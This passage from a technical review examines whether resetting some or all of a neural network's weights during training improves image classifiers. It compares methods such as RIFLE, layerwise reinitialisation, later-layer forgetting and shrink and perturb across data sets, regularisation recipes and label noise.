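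The reported gains were large on small data sets. On Flower-102, which has 102 kinds of flower and only ten training images of each, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 48.5% in the first generation to 56.2% in the tenth. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 rose from 74.5% to 75.3% over five generations. Across five small data sets, the gain was larger where the classes were easier to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.49 without Flower-102. All these gains are relative to the first generation, which had trained for a fraction of the time.

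### The final layer

When a network pre-trained on a large data set is fine-tuned on a smaller task with different classes, its final layer must be replaced, while the layers below continue from their trained values. In *RIFLE*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) observed that the new layer fits a small data set quickly. The loss then becomes so small that the lower layers receive almost no gradient and hardly adapt to the new task. On CUB-200, the gradients had nearly vanished after 20 of the 40 epochs, and on Flower-102 after ten.

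RIFLE divides the training epochs into equal periods and gives the final layer fresh random weights at the start of each one. Each reset raises the errors, so the lower layers receive sizeable gradients again. The final layer's learning rate also restarts with each period and falls along a cosine curve, which gives the layer time to settle.

The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all nine image-classification tests, usually by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.1% on CUB-200 and from 60.4% to 62.3% on a food data set with 30 training images per class. Every run lasted 40 epochs, so extra training cannot explain the difference.

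Li and colleagues tested resets and the cyclic learning rate separately, since the restarted learning rate could explain the improvement. Resets alone beat ordinary fine-tuning in eight of the nine tests, while the cyclic learning rate alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in eight of the nine.

Resetting only the final layer can help a pre-trained network, even though that layer holds less than 2% of the weights in a ResNet-50 with 200 classes. But in the warm-start tests of *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, resetting the final layers helped only VGG-16. The networks in those tests had first trained on a small, partly mislabelled sample, so their lower layers were probably less useful than layers trained on ImageNet.

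### All layers above a rising boundary

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed layerwise reinitialisation around the common observation that lower layers learn general patterns and upper layers more specialised ones. Their scheme splits the network into K blocks from bottom to top and records the size of each layer's starting weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. For each block k, beginning with the lowest, it then carries out these steps N times:

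1. Rescale the weights of blocks 1 to k to their starting size. If a layer's size has grown from 10 to 25, this multiplies each of its weights by 0.4.
2. Pass a sample of training examples through the network, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of block k's outputs.
3. Insert a fixed normalisation step after block k, which replaces each output x with (x − μ)/σ. If the step is already there, update μ and σ.
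4. Give every layer above block k fresh random weights.
5. Train the whole network until it converges, including the blocks that kept their weights.

The smallest network in the experiments has four convolutional blocks, followed by a fully connected layer and an output layer. With N = 1, it goes through four rounds.

| Round | Blocks that keep their rescaled weights | Layers with new random weights |
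|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, fully connected, output |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, fully connected, output |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, fully connected, output |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | fully connected, output |

Round 1 is ordinary training with one extra normalisation step, because nothing has been learned yet. After that, blocks 1 and 2 are never reset, block 3 is reset once, block 4 twice, and the top two layers three times, so lower blocks train longer without interruption.

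The resets matter more than the accompanying steps. In a test with VGG-16, rescaling and normalising without any resets left accuracy unchanged at about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100, while adding the resets raised it to about 75% and 42%. But the resets can fail without the other steps. When the VGG-16 had no normalisation layers, the scheme without step 3 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 34% to 24%, while the scheme with step 3 raised it to 42%. Freezing the lower blocks in step 5 also failed, as training accuracy stayed at 100% for about five rounds and then fell to 1%.

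Zhou and colleagues, however, found that the rescaling and normalisation steps lowered the score in their own set-up, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation. On Flower-102 the full scheme scored 62.8%. Dropping both steps raised this to 66.0%, and leaving the batch normalisation parameters alone as well raised it to 68.4%. The extra steps seem useful mainly in networks that are otherwise hard to train after a reset.

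Layerwise reinitialisation also depends on how the network is divided into blocks. Zaidi and colleagues point out that this must be decided in advance for each architecture. They split the same ResNet-18 into two blocks in one version and five in another.

### The same upper layers at every stage

Zhou and colleagues use a simpler scheme, later-layer forgetting, which resets every layer above a fixed boundary at the start of each stage and keeps every layer below it. They chose the upper layers because networks tend to fit difficult examples there. The boundary has to be tuned, but they searched only the beginnings and middles of blocks, which left at most six candidates.

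Resetting only the upper layers can still reset most of the network's weights, since upper layers usually have more channels. In their ResNet-18 for Flower-102, the last block and the output layer held 75% of the weights. To check whether position mattered, they reset the lowest layers instead, which held 25% of the weights in one version and 6% in another. Both versions did worse than a network trained for the same number of epochs without resets.

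### Five schemes on a task with a known answer

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a toy task in which only three of the 128 input numbers carry any signal, so we know exactly which features the network should ignore, unlike with real photographs. Their network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the reset schemes divided the 1,800 training steps into nine rounds of 200.

All the networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but their accuracy on new ones varied widely.

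| Scheme | Test accuracy (%) | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 50.7 | ±5.4 |
| Smallest weights | 53.4 | ±0.7 |
| Fixed random subset | 66.1 | ±2.1 |
| Final fully connected layers | 68.6 | ±2.1 |
| Layerwise reinitialisation | 72.3 | ±3.6 |
| Redrawn random subset | 72.9 | ±0.9 |

Resetting the smallest weights barely helped. These weights contribute least to the output, so resetting them probably changes the network very little and lets it return to nearly the same solution. The results for the redrawn random subset and the layerwise scheme were too close to rank, given their spread.

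The layerwise result is surprising because all the noise enters through the first layer, which holds about three quarters of this network's weights, and the layerwise scheme never gives that layer new random values. Any improvement in that layer has to come from rescaling it or from training it further under new upper layers. A simpler explanation is that the noise harmed the network through combinations formed in higher layers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

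The gain from resets depends on the strength of the signal. When the three informative numbers were twice as large, the network without resets already reached 94.6%, and the layerwise scheme reached 99.8%. When they were half as large, the network without resets scored about 19%, where guessing gives 12.5%, and the layerwise scheme scored only 25%.

### Twelve data sets and four networks

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then ran more than 2,000 experiments on 12 image datasets, each with between 3,000 and 60,000 training images. They used the simple four-block network, VGG-16, MobileNet (a compact network designed for phones) and ResNet-50. On a given network, all the schemes used the same number of stages, from four for the simple network to 16 for ResNet-50. The network without resets could train for the same total number of steps.

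The table gives test accuracy without data augmentation for some of these combinations. Oxford-IIIT has 3,680 training photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, and Caltech-101 has 3,060 photographs of objects. The two CIFAR datasets have 50,000 each.

| Data and network | No resets | Smallest weights | Fixed subset | Redrawn subset | Final layers | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT, VGG-16 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 29.7 | 25.6 |
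| Oxford-IIIT, MobileNet | 13.4 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| Caltech-101, VGG-16 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| Caltech-101, MobileNet | 36.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 77.7 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 44.7 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 50.9 |

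No scheme was best in every case. Resetting the final layers was best by a wide margin for VGG-16 on the two small datasets. In VGG-16, this scheme resets the fully connected layers, which are unusually large. It helped much less on MobileNet, which has only a small output layer. Layerwise reinitialisation came first or second in all eight rows.

To test whether such differences were due to chance, they repeated the experiments with and without augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and with two kinds of random starting weights. They counted how often each method beat each of the others, and used an exact binomial test to calculate how likely such a count would be if the two methods were equally good. Layerwise reinitialisation beat training without resets on all four networks, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. On MobileNet it also beat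 every other scheme. On the simple network and VGG-16 it beat the three schemes that pick individual weights but not the one that resets the final layers. On ResNet-50 all five schemes beat training without resets, and after the correction the layerwise scheme had no significant lead over the other four. No scheme was significantly better than the layerwise one on any network.

These tests count only the number of wins, so a gain of 0.2 points weighs as much as one of 15. Also, repeated runs on the same data set with slightly different settings are not fully independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

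The training settings are a larger concern. The experiments used one learning rate and one weight decay for all data sets and networks, chosen so that every combination could reach 100% training accuracy. Many of the scores are far below what tuned training achieves, and a reset may partly make up for a poor learning rate. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also varied the learning rate, momentum, dropout and weight decay for VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the layerwise scheme still consistently performed best. But the strongest weight decay they tried there was 0.00001, a fiftieth of the common value for such networks.

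They concluded that resets do not seem to help on large data sets. They based this on a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules fitted to their results, which predicts the best scheme from the network and the data. In the tree, the only case where most schemes did no better than ordinary training was ResNet-50 with a large training set. The conclusion fits VGG-16 and MobileNet less well, since they gained 4.6 and 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, one of the larger data sets. Resets gained almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 pictures of clothing, but accuracy there was already above 92%. Zaidi and colleagues also found gains on ImageNet when they trained without data augmentation, so the number of images cannot be the only factor.

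### Why the baseline must train equally long

Extra training can raise accuracy without any resets, and this matters most on small data sets, where one stage contains few gradient steps. Flower-102 has 1,020 training images, or 32 batches of 32, so 200 epochs take only 6,400 steps. A typical 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 takes about 78,000.

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 without resets for as many epochs as all the stages combined. The table shows test accuracy after one stage, then after either ten more stages or the same number of epochs without resets. All runs used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1.

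| Method | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 51.0 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.6 |
| Plain training, equally long | 66.9 | 70.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 66.2 |
| Knowledge evolution | 63.3 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| Later-layer forgetting | 70.9 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 68.5 |

On the flowers data set, knowledge evolution improved on the first stage by 12.2 points, close to the gain that Taha and colleagues had reported with the same loss. Plain training improved by 15.9 points in the same number of epochs. The original measurements were sound, but the comparison did not show that the resets caused the gain, because longer training produces it without them. Later-layer forgetting still beat plain training on all five data sets, by 2.0 to 5.5 points.

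The criticism of knowledge evolution does not hold in every setting. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with CS-KD, a regulariser that pushes the network to give similar outputs for different images of the same class. With CS-KD, long plain training overfitted on some data sets, and accuracy on the indoor scenes fell from 58.6% to 56.1%. Knowledge evolution then beat plain training on three of the five data sets with ResNet-18, and on all five with the much deeper DenseNet-169. Resetting a random subset of weights may therefore protect against overfitting when training runs too long, even where it adds nothing to a well-chosen run.

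A reset scheme can also look better than it is when the baseline is trained for too long. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 54.4% after one stage, and later-layer forgetting raised this to 56.9% after ten more. Plain training for the same total length lowered it to 49.3%. The gain from forgetting is therefore 7.6 points over the long plain run but 2.5 over the short one, which is the better comparison because the extra plain training only reduced accuracy. A fair baseline has the same training budget but can stop early. Zaidi and colleagues ensured this by giving all methods the same number of steps and keeping the weights with the best validation accuracy.

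On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, later-layer forgetting did not improve on strong baselines. A wide residual network scored 96.3% on CIFAR-10 after long training without resets and 95.9% with three extra stages of resets. On CIFAR-100 it scored 81.3% and 81.0%. A DenseNet did not improve either, although the scheme reset only its output layer. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, while the flowers dataset has ten.

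Zhou and colleagues also compared later-layer forgetting with the layerwise scheme after eight extra stages. They ran the layerwise scheme without rescaling and normalisation, which had worked best for them. Later-layer forgetting was ahead in nine of ten comparisons, usually by one or two points. It had the advantage of a boundary tuned for each data set, while the layerwise scheme has no such setting.

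Runs with weight resets also restart the learning rate, which ordinary training does not. To test whether this explains the gain, Zaidi and colleagues restarted the cosine schedule at every stage without resetting any weights. On CIFAR-100, with augmentation but no weight decay, this gave 71.0% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Layerwise reinitialisation gave 74.6% and shrink and perturb 75.4%, so the restarts did not produce the gain in this setting.

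### How much to reset, and how often

A larger reset removes more of what the network has learned and takes longer to recover from. Suppose a network needs two epochs to recover from a small reset and 15 to recover from a full one, and the budget is 200 epochs. Training in ten stages involves nine resets, so recovery takes 18 epochs in total with small resets and 135 with full ones. With 20 stages of ten epochs each, every stage ends before the network can recover from a full reset.

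Zaidi and colleagues tested a method that replaces every weight between stages and trains each new network to match the previous one's outputs as well as the labels. On CIFAR-10 without other regularisation, it reached 84.0% accuracy, against 83.8% for ordinary training. Under the same budget, layerwise reinitialisation reached 87.6% and shrink and perturb 88.8%. These two methods carry part of the old network into the next stage, so they need fewer steps to recover their earlier performance.

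A reset can also be too small. According to Zhou and colleagues, a network returns to the same solution if it forgets too little, and cannot build on earlier stages if it forgets too much. The share of weights reset is a poor guide to how much the network forgets. Resetting under 2% of the weights in a pre-trained ResNet-50 was enough to improve it, while resetting 36% of a ResNet-18 by knowledge evolution soon stopped having much effect. The drop in training accuracy after the reset is a more direct measure, because it shows how much the network has to relearn.

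Zaidi and colleagues varied the number of stages, T, from 2 to 25 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while holding the total number of epochs fixed. Without other regularisation, every value beat ordinary training, and the best were usually between 5 and 20. With full regularisation, accuracy fell each time the number of stages increased.

When the length of each stage is fixed instead, adding stages also lengthens training, and the benefit of the resets levels off early. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, later-layer forgetting beat equally long plain training on the flower dataset by 4.0 points after both three and ten extra stages. On the bird dataset, its lead shrank from 4.7 points to 2.0. Both methods kept improving, but the later resets added little beyond what longer training achieved alone.

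Rounds need not run to convergence. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues shortened them and compared each scheme with ordinary training for the same total number of steps. Most of the schemes soon overtook ordinary training. In VGG-16, the network also fitted the training data much faster in later rounds than in the first, so rounds need fewer steps as the lower layers improve.

*Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise* (Bae, Song and Jeong, 2024) describes a method that resets the network at random moments instead of in fixed stages. At every training step, the network returns with a small probability r to a checkpoint from earlier in training, and otherwise takes a normal gradient step. The average gap between returns is 1/r steps, or 1,000 steps if r is 0.001. Strictly speaking, returning to a checkpoint is not a reset. The idea comes from the physics of random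 search, where a searcher that sometimes goes back to a known place can find a target sooner than one that keeps drifting away.

Continual backpropagation resets a few units at a time throughout training. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output, and gives new weights to the least useful ones. One setting protects new units for a minimum number of steps so that they have time to become useful, and another fixes the replacement rate. With 512 eligible units and a rate of 0.0001 per step, the method replaces about one unit every 20 steps. Han and colleagues compared their method, FIRE, with continual backpropagation and with DASH, a 2024 variant of shrinking. DASH shrinks weights by different amounts depending on how well their direction agrees with that of the loss gradient. It aims to shrink the weights used to memorise noise and spare those that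 encode useful features.

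## Do resets still help a network that is already well regularised?

Many of the gains described so far came from networks with few safeguards against overfitting, or with a learning rate and weight decay not tuned for the task. Most modern training runs combine data augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, so resets are useful in practice only if they improve on that combination. Zaidi and colleagues tested this by training over 15,000 image classifiers. Resets raised accuracy by several points without the other methods, but added almost nothing when all of them were in place and well tuned, except when some of the training labels were wrong.

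### How the comparison worked

Zaidi and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-18, and repeated parts of the study with MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, and PreAct-ResNet-18, which applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and ran a smaller test on the full ImageNet.

Every CIFAR run lasted 200 epochs, with or without resets, which is about 80,000 gradient steps in batches of 125 images. A run with five stages had 40 epochs per stage, and a run with 25 stages had eight. The hyperparameter search covered five learning rates and five weight decays for each method, plus up to five numbers of stages for the reset methods, which makes as many as 125 combinations for one method on one data set. All runs kept the weights with the best validation accuracy, so even the "unregularised" networks benefited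 from early stopping.

Zaidi and colleagues concentrated on shrink and perturb with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, values they chose in early experiments and then kept for every network and data set. At each reset, a weight of 0.80 whose newly initialised value is 0.05 becomes 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.325. They also tested layerwise reinitialisation.

They compared the methods under four training recipes, each of which adds one technique to the one before:

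1. A constant learning rate and no other regularisation.
2. Data augmentation, which here means random horizontal flips and small random shifts of the image.
3. Cosine annealing of the learning rate. In runs with resets, the curve restarts at every stage.
4. Weight decay.

### From no regularisation to the full recipe

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the ResNet-18.

| Recipe | CIFAR-10, no resets | CIFAR-10, shrink and perturb | CIFAR-100, no resets | CIFAR-100, shrink and perturb |
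|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 83.8 | 88.8 | 55.5 | 63.1 |
| Augmentation | 92.5 | 93.1 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| Augmentation and cosine schedule | 92.8 | 94.1 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Augmentation, cosine schedule and weight decay | 95.0 | 94.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 |

Shrink and perturb gained 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on CIFAR-100 when it was the only regulariser. With the full recipe, it scored 0.3 and 0.4 points below ordinary training, about the size of the spread between repeated runs (up to 0.2 points either way). Layerwise reinitialisation showed a similar pattern, gaining 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 without regularisation and losing 0.4 with the full recipe.

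Even where resets helped, they were weaker than standard regularisers. On CIFAR-100, shrink and perturb raised the unregularised network's accuracy from 55.5% to 63.1%, while flips and shifts alone raised it to 70.8%.

On CIFAR-100, the gain from shrink and perturb fell from 7.6 points to 1.1 with augmentation, rose to 4.2 with the cosine schedule, and then disappeared with weight decay. The cosine schedule did little for ordinary training but added 3.5 points to shrink and perturb, perhaps because a low learning rate at the end of each stage gives the network time to settle before the next reset. Weight decay added 6.7 points to ordinary training but only 2.1 to shrink and perturb. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that the two methods overlap, since both keep the weights small.

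Weight decay alone does not make resets redundant, though. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with a cosine schedule and weight decay but no augmentation scored 59.1% without resets and 63.7% with shrink and perturb. With augmentation, ordinary training reached 70.8% and shrink and perturb 69.7%. Zaidi and colleagues call these ImageNet results preliminary and report no spread between runs, so the 1.1-point loss with augmentation could be chance. The 4.6-point gain without augmentation is less likely to be chance.

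Failure to fit the training data cannot explain the differences on the CIFAR sets. In Zaidi and colleagues' training curves for these sets, networks with and without resets reached close to 100% training accuracy, both unregularised and with the full recipe.

### The best number of stages

The best number of stages was usually 5 to 20 without regularisation, but with the full recipe each increase in the number of stages lowered accuracy, so the best number was one, meaning no resets. The same contrast held for MobileNetV2 on both CIFAR data sets.

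The last row of the table above gives the most favourable result for resets, because Zaidi and colleagues tuned the number of stages and reported the tuned result. With the number fixed at five, the best shrink and perturb score on CIFAR-100 was 77.2%, slightly below the 77.5% in the table.

One plausible reason for the decline is that a well-regularised network needs a long uninterrupted run. Augmentation and weight decay both make it fit the training set more slowly, and a run of 25 stages leaves it only eight epochs to recover from each reset.

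### Sensitivity to the learning rate and weight decay

Resets made the result depend less on two settings that take a lot of compute to tune. The next table covers CIFAR-100 with augmentation and the cosine schedule. Each column is a learning rate, and each cell gives accuracy for ordinary training, then for shrink and perturb with five stages.

| Weight decay | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
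|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 / 74.0 | 69.3 / 74.7 | 71.2 / 73.9 | 71.2 / 74.0 | 71.3 / 73.4 |
| 0.0001 | 67.6 / 73.9 | 70.6 / 74.9 | 73.4 / 75.0 | 74.2 / 74.4 | 74.6 / 74.0 |
| 0.0005 | 70.2 / 74.7 | 73.6 / 75.2 | 76.5 / 76.2 | 77.4 / 76.0 | 77.7 / 75.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.7 / 75.3 | 75.3 / 75.7 | 77.5 / 77.2 | 77.9 / 76.3 | 77.9 / 75.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.4 / 75.8 | 77.3 / 76.5 | 76.8 / 75.4 | 74.6 / 74.0 | 67.4 / 67.9 |

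Shrink and perturb stayed above 73% in 24 of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, although Zaidi and colleagues write that it did so in all of them. With the highest learning rate and strongest weight decay, both shrink and perturb and ordinary training dropped below 68%. Across the other 24 combinations, ordinary training ranged over 10.3 points and shrink and perturb over 3.8.

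Shrink and perturb helps mainly when the product of the learning rate and the weight decay is small. This product is the fraction by which weight decay shrinks a weight at each step of plain gradient descent. Shrink and perturb beats ordinary training in all 12 cells where the product is below 0.00001, by as much as 6.4 points, and loses in every cell above that value except in the corner. Ordinary training does best when the product is around 0.00005 to 0.0001. Shrink and perturb therefore seems to make up for weight decay that is too weak, and it slightly hurts performance when the weight decay is right.

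A poorly tuned baseline can make resets look much better than they are. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, both ordinary choices, resets beat the baseline by 4.3 points. When both methods are tuned, resets do slightly worse. Zaidi and colleagues warn other researchers about this and connect it to the experiments of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which used a single learning rate and weight decay for every network and data set.

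The same table supports using resets when a hyperparameter search isn't practical. At moderate settings, shrink and perturb loses about two points at worst and gains six at best. It adds settings of its own (λ, γ and the number of stages), but λ and γ never needed retuning across the data sets in the study.

Resets also change the best learning rate. In example runs on CIFAR without regularisation, it was on average ten times smaller with resets than for ordinary training. A comparison that reuses the learning rate from ordinary training may therefore put resets at a disadvantage.

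### Cyclical learning rates

Stochastic gradient descent with warm restarts (SGDR) restarts the learning rate at every stage without resetting any weights. With augmentation and a cosine schedule but no weight decay, it gave none of the gain from weight resets. Under the full recipe on CIFAR-100, SGDR scored 77.5%, just below the 77.9% of ordinary training. Shrink and perturb, which also restarts the learning rate, scored the same as SGDR.

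### Adding self-distillation

Resets combine naturally with self-distillation, since training already runs in stages and each stage leaves behind a finished network. In every stage after the first, the network from the end of the previous stage acts as a teacher, and the current network minimises

L(θ) + β · KL(teacher ‖ current network)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current network's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the current network gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.17. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match. The weight β was 1 on CIFAR and 2 on Tiny ImageNet. Zaidi and colleagues computed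 the teacher's predictions once and stored them, so distillation added almost nothing to the training time.

Distillation carries some of what the old network learned across the reset, so it could produce a gain even if the reset contributed nothing. The control for this replaces all the weights at every stage, leaving distillation as the only link between one network and the next. It is a version of born-again networks, an earlier method that trains a series of fresh networks, each to match the one before. The original method gave every network a full training run, whereas this control trained them all within 200 epochs.

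The table compares the control with ordinary training and with shrink and perturb on CIFAR-100.

| Recipe | No resets | Full resets with distillation | Shrink and perturb | Shrink and perturb with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 55.5 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| Augmentation | 70.8 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Augmentation and cosine schedule | 71.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Full recipe | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.0 |

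Full resets with distillation stayed within a point of ordinary training in every row and on CIFAR-10. Partial resets were several points better in the rows where resets helped, so distillation cannot be the main source of the gain under a fixed budget. This control is weak evidence of what distillation would do with more training, because a fully reset network spends most of a short stage relearning.

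On the CIFAR data sets, distillation helped most with augmentation alone, adding 2.1 points to shrink and perturb on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. It added little or nothing in the other settings. Zaidi and colleagues write that, without regularisation, distillation helped more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, but their figures show the reverse. Distillation slightly lowered the accuracy of both reset methods on CIFAR-10 and raised both on CIFAR-100, by 0.4 points for shrink and perturb and 1.5 for the layerwise scheme.

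Tiny ImageNet is the one clean-label case in the study where a reset method beat the full recipe. These are the scores for PreAct-ResNet-18:

| Recipe | No resets | Shrink and perturb | Shrink and perturb with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Full recipe | 59.1 | 59.0 | 61.0 |

The gain of 1.9 points under the full recipe is several times the spread between runs, but it needs distillation, since shrink and perturb alone matched ordinary training. To save computation, Zaidi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training only and reused them for the resets, which put the resets at a disadvantage. This may also explain why shrink and perturb gained only 1.9 points on this data set without regularisation, against 5.0 and 7.6 on the CIFAR sets.

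However, the study includes no Tiny ImageNet run that combines full resets with distillation, or that distils from a separately trained network. The extra 1.9 points could therefore come from distillation with any reasonable teacher, with the reset only providing a convenient time to introduce one.

### What the study leaves open

Zaidi and colleagues note that they tested only convolutional image classifiers and, apart from ImageNet, only small images. Their findings may also depend on the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues also found no gain on CIFAR, but they did find a gain on data sets with far fewer images per class, so resets may still help well-regularised networks trained on very little data. On the toy task of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which has only 256 training examples, layerwise resets improved a network that already had weight decay.

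"Full regularisation" is also a modest standard, since flips and shifts are among the mildest forms of augmentation. Many newer recipes mix images together or apply random sequences of stronger distortions. If resets mainly substitute for missing regularisation, they should help even less with these stronger recipes, but Zaidi and colleagues did not test this.

### Newer recipes and transformers

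Several studies from 2024 to 2026 apply resets to transformers or to networks with fuller training recipes. In nearly all of them the data change during training, so a reset has to undo the effects of a warm start as well as regularise. None repeats Zaidi and colleagues' comparison, which used fixed data and an equal number of steps.

The closest experiment to that recipe is by Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*. They trained a ResNet-18 first on 70 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100, with flips, crops, a cosine schedule and the Adam optimiser. Continuing from the old weights unchanged was slower and less accurate than training from scratch. Shrink and perturb, with an untuned λ of 0.4 and noise factor of 0.001, reached higher accuracy than training from scratch, and sooner. When they combined it with a penalty that pulls weights toward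 their starting values, less frequent sampling of the easiest and hardest old images, and a shorter learning-rate schedule, they matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation.

This result conflicts less with Zaidi and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Verwimp and colleagues treat weight penalties as a separate addition, so their test of shrink and perturb resembles the recipe with augmentation and a cosine schedule but no weight decay, where Zaidi and colleagues also found a gain of about four points. The training budgets differ too. Verwimp and colleagues leave out the training on the first 70 classes, so their warm-started network had more training in total than the one it beat.

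Two related studies of warm starts tested resets on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, shrink and perturb still helped when added to weight decay and augmentation, but the first round of training was unusually damaging. It used a small sample with half the labels wrong and lasted 1,000 epochs, so that the network took as many steps as it would on the full dataset. Han and colleagues used correct labels and found that both DASH and shrink and perturb were among the best methods on ViT-Tiny. Three methods that reset individual units, including continual backpropagation, did poorly on images in general.

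Resetting units also did little for a much larger transformer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained ViT-B/16 on 200 successive tasks, each to tell apart five CIFAR-100 classes. Its average accuracy was 0.590, 14.9% below that of a network that started each task with new random weights and a fresh optimiser. They tried five configurations of continual backpropagation, all in the feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately, and these helped only marginally. An optimiser that adjusts its own step size helped much more.

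Sun and colleagues conclude from this that resets fail to restore a transformer's ability to learn, which is broader than their experiment supports. Their best reference point was a complete reset before each task, and continual backpropagation was the only partial reset they tried. They also applied it very slowly. At the fastest rate they used across all blocks, 0.000008 per step, replacing as many units as a layer contains would take 125,000 steps. Two of the five configurations applied it only to the first block, although Sun and colleagues found that the damage was worst in the deeper ones.

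*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) tests a single selective reset of a pre-trained network just before fine-tuning. On a data set of texture photographs, ViT-B16 reached 71.8% accuracy with the best variant of the reset and 71.6% without a reset. Both figures varied by almost 0.9 points between runs, and two other variants did worse than no reset. On a set of fruit photographs the gain was 0.7 points, but training took four epochs longer. The paper describes the improvements for this transformer as small but consistent across data sets. Choosing the best of several variants on each data set would tend to produce small gains even if the resets had no effect.

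## Do resets help when some training labels are wrong?

Wrong labels give a clearer test of memorisation than correct ones, because the network can't infer them from the other training images. Researchers can corrupt a known share of the training labels, keep the test labels correct, and count how many wrong labels the network has fitted.

### Which labels does a network fit first?

Image networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. Bae and colleagues found that the share of mislabelled training images for which a network predicted the true class rose early in training, as the network learned general patterns, then fell as it memorised the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) offers a theory of this for a two-layer convolutional network, in which learning happens in two stages, and uses it to explain why stopping early works.

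Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some training answers deliberately wrong. Each gradient step used the whole training set. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones from the first epochs, and a three-layer network showed the same early pattern on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that, in this kind of training, a wrongly labelled example can produce a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. The reset experiments below used small batches of photographs, and in that setting the usual order appears to hold.

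Liu and Lu also found that memorised errors can hide a rule without destroying it. After training a network with 80% of the training answers wrong, they kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each hidden unit's weights. The resulting network answered new sums almost perfectly.

### Random labels under the full recipe

Zaidi and colleagues gave 20% or 40% of the training images random labels and left the test set unchanged. They used their full training recipe, under which resets had helped very little when the labels were correct. With random labels, shrink and perturb and layerwise reinitialisation both beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shrink and perturb also beat it on Tiny ImageNet, where the researchers did not test layerwise reinitialisation. The advantage grew with the share of random labels.

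Adding self-distillation improved the results further. On Tiny ImageNet with 40% random labels, shrink and perturb with self-distillation beat ordinary training by more than 15 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points when the labels were correct.

Distillation helps more when labels are wrong, perhaps because the teacher's probabilities can outweigh a wrong label. Training on the label and the teacher's probabilities together is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two. On Tiny ImageNet the teacher's probabilities had twice the weight of the label. Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "truck", and the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "truck" 0.1. The averaged target is (0 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 0.47 for "cat" and (1 + 2 × 0.1)/3 = 0.40 for "truck", so the true class has the higher target. This works only if the teacher has not memorised the wrong label, and it is less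 likely to have done so after a short stage than after a full training run.

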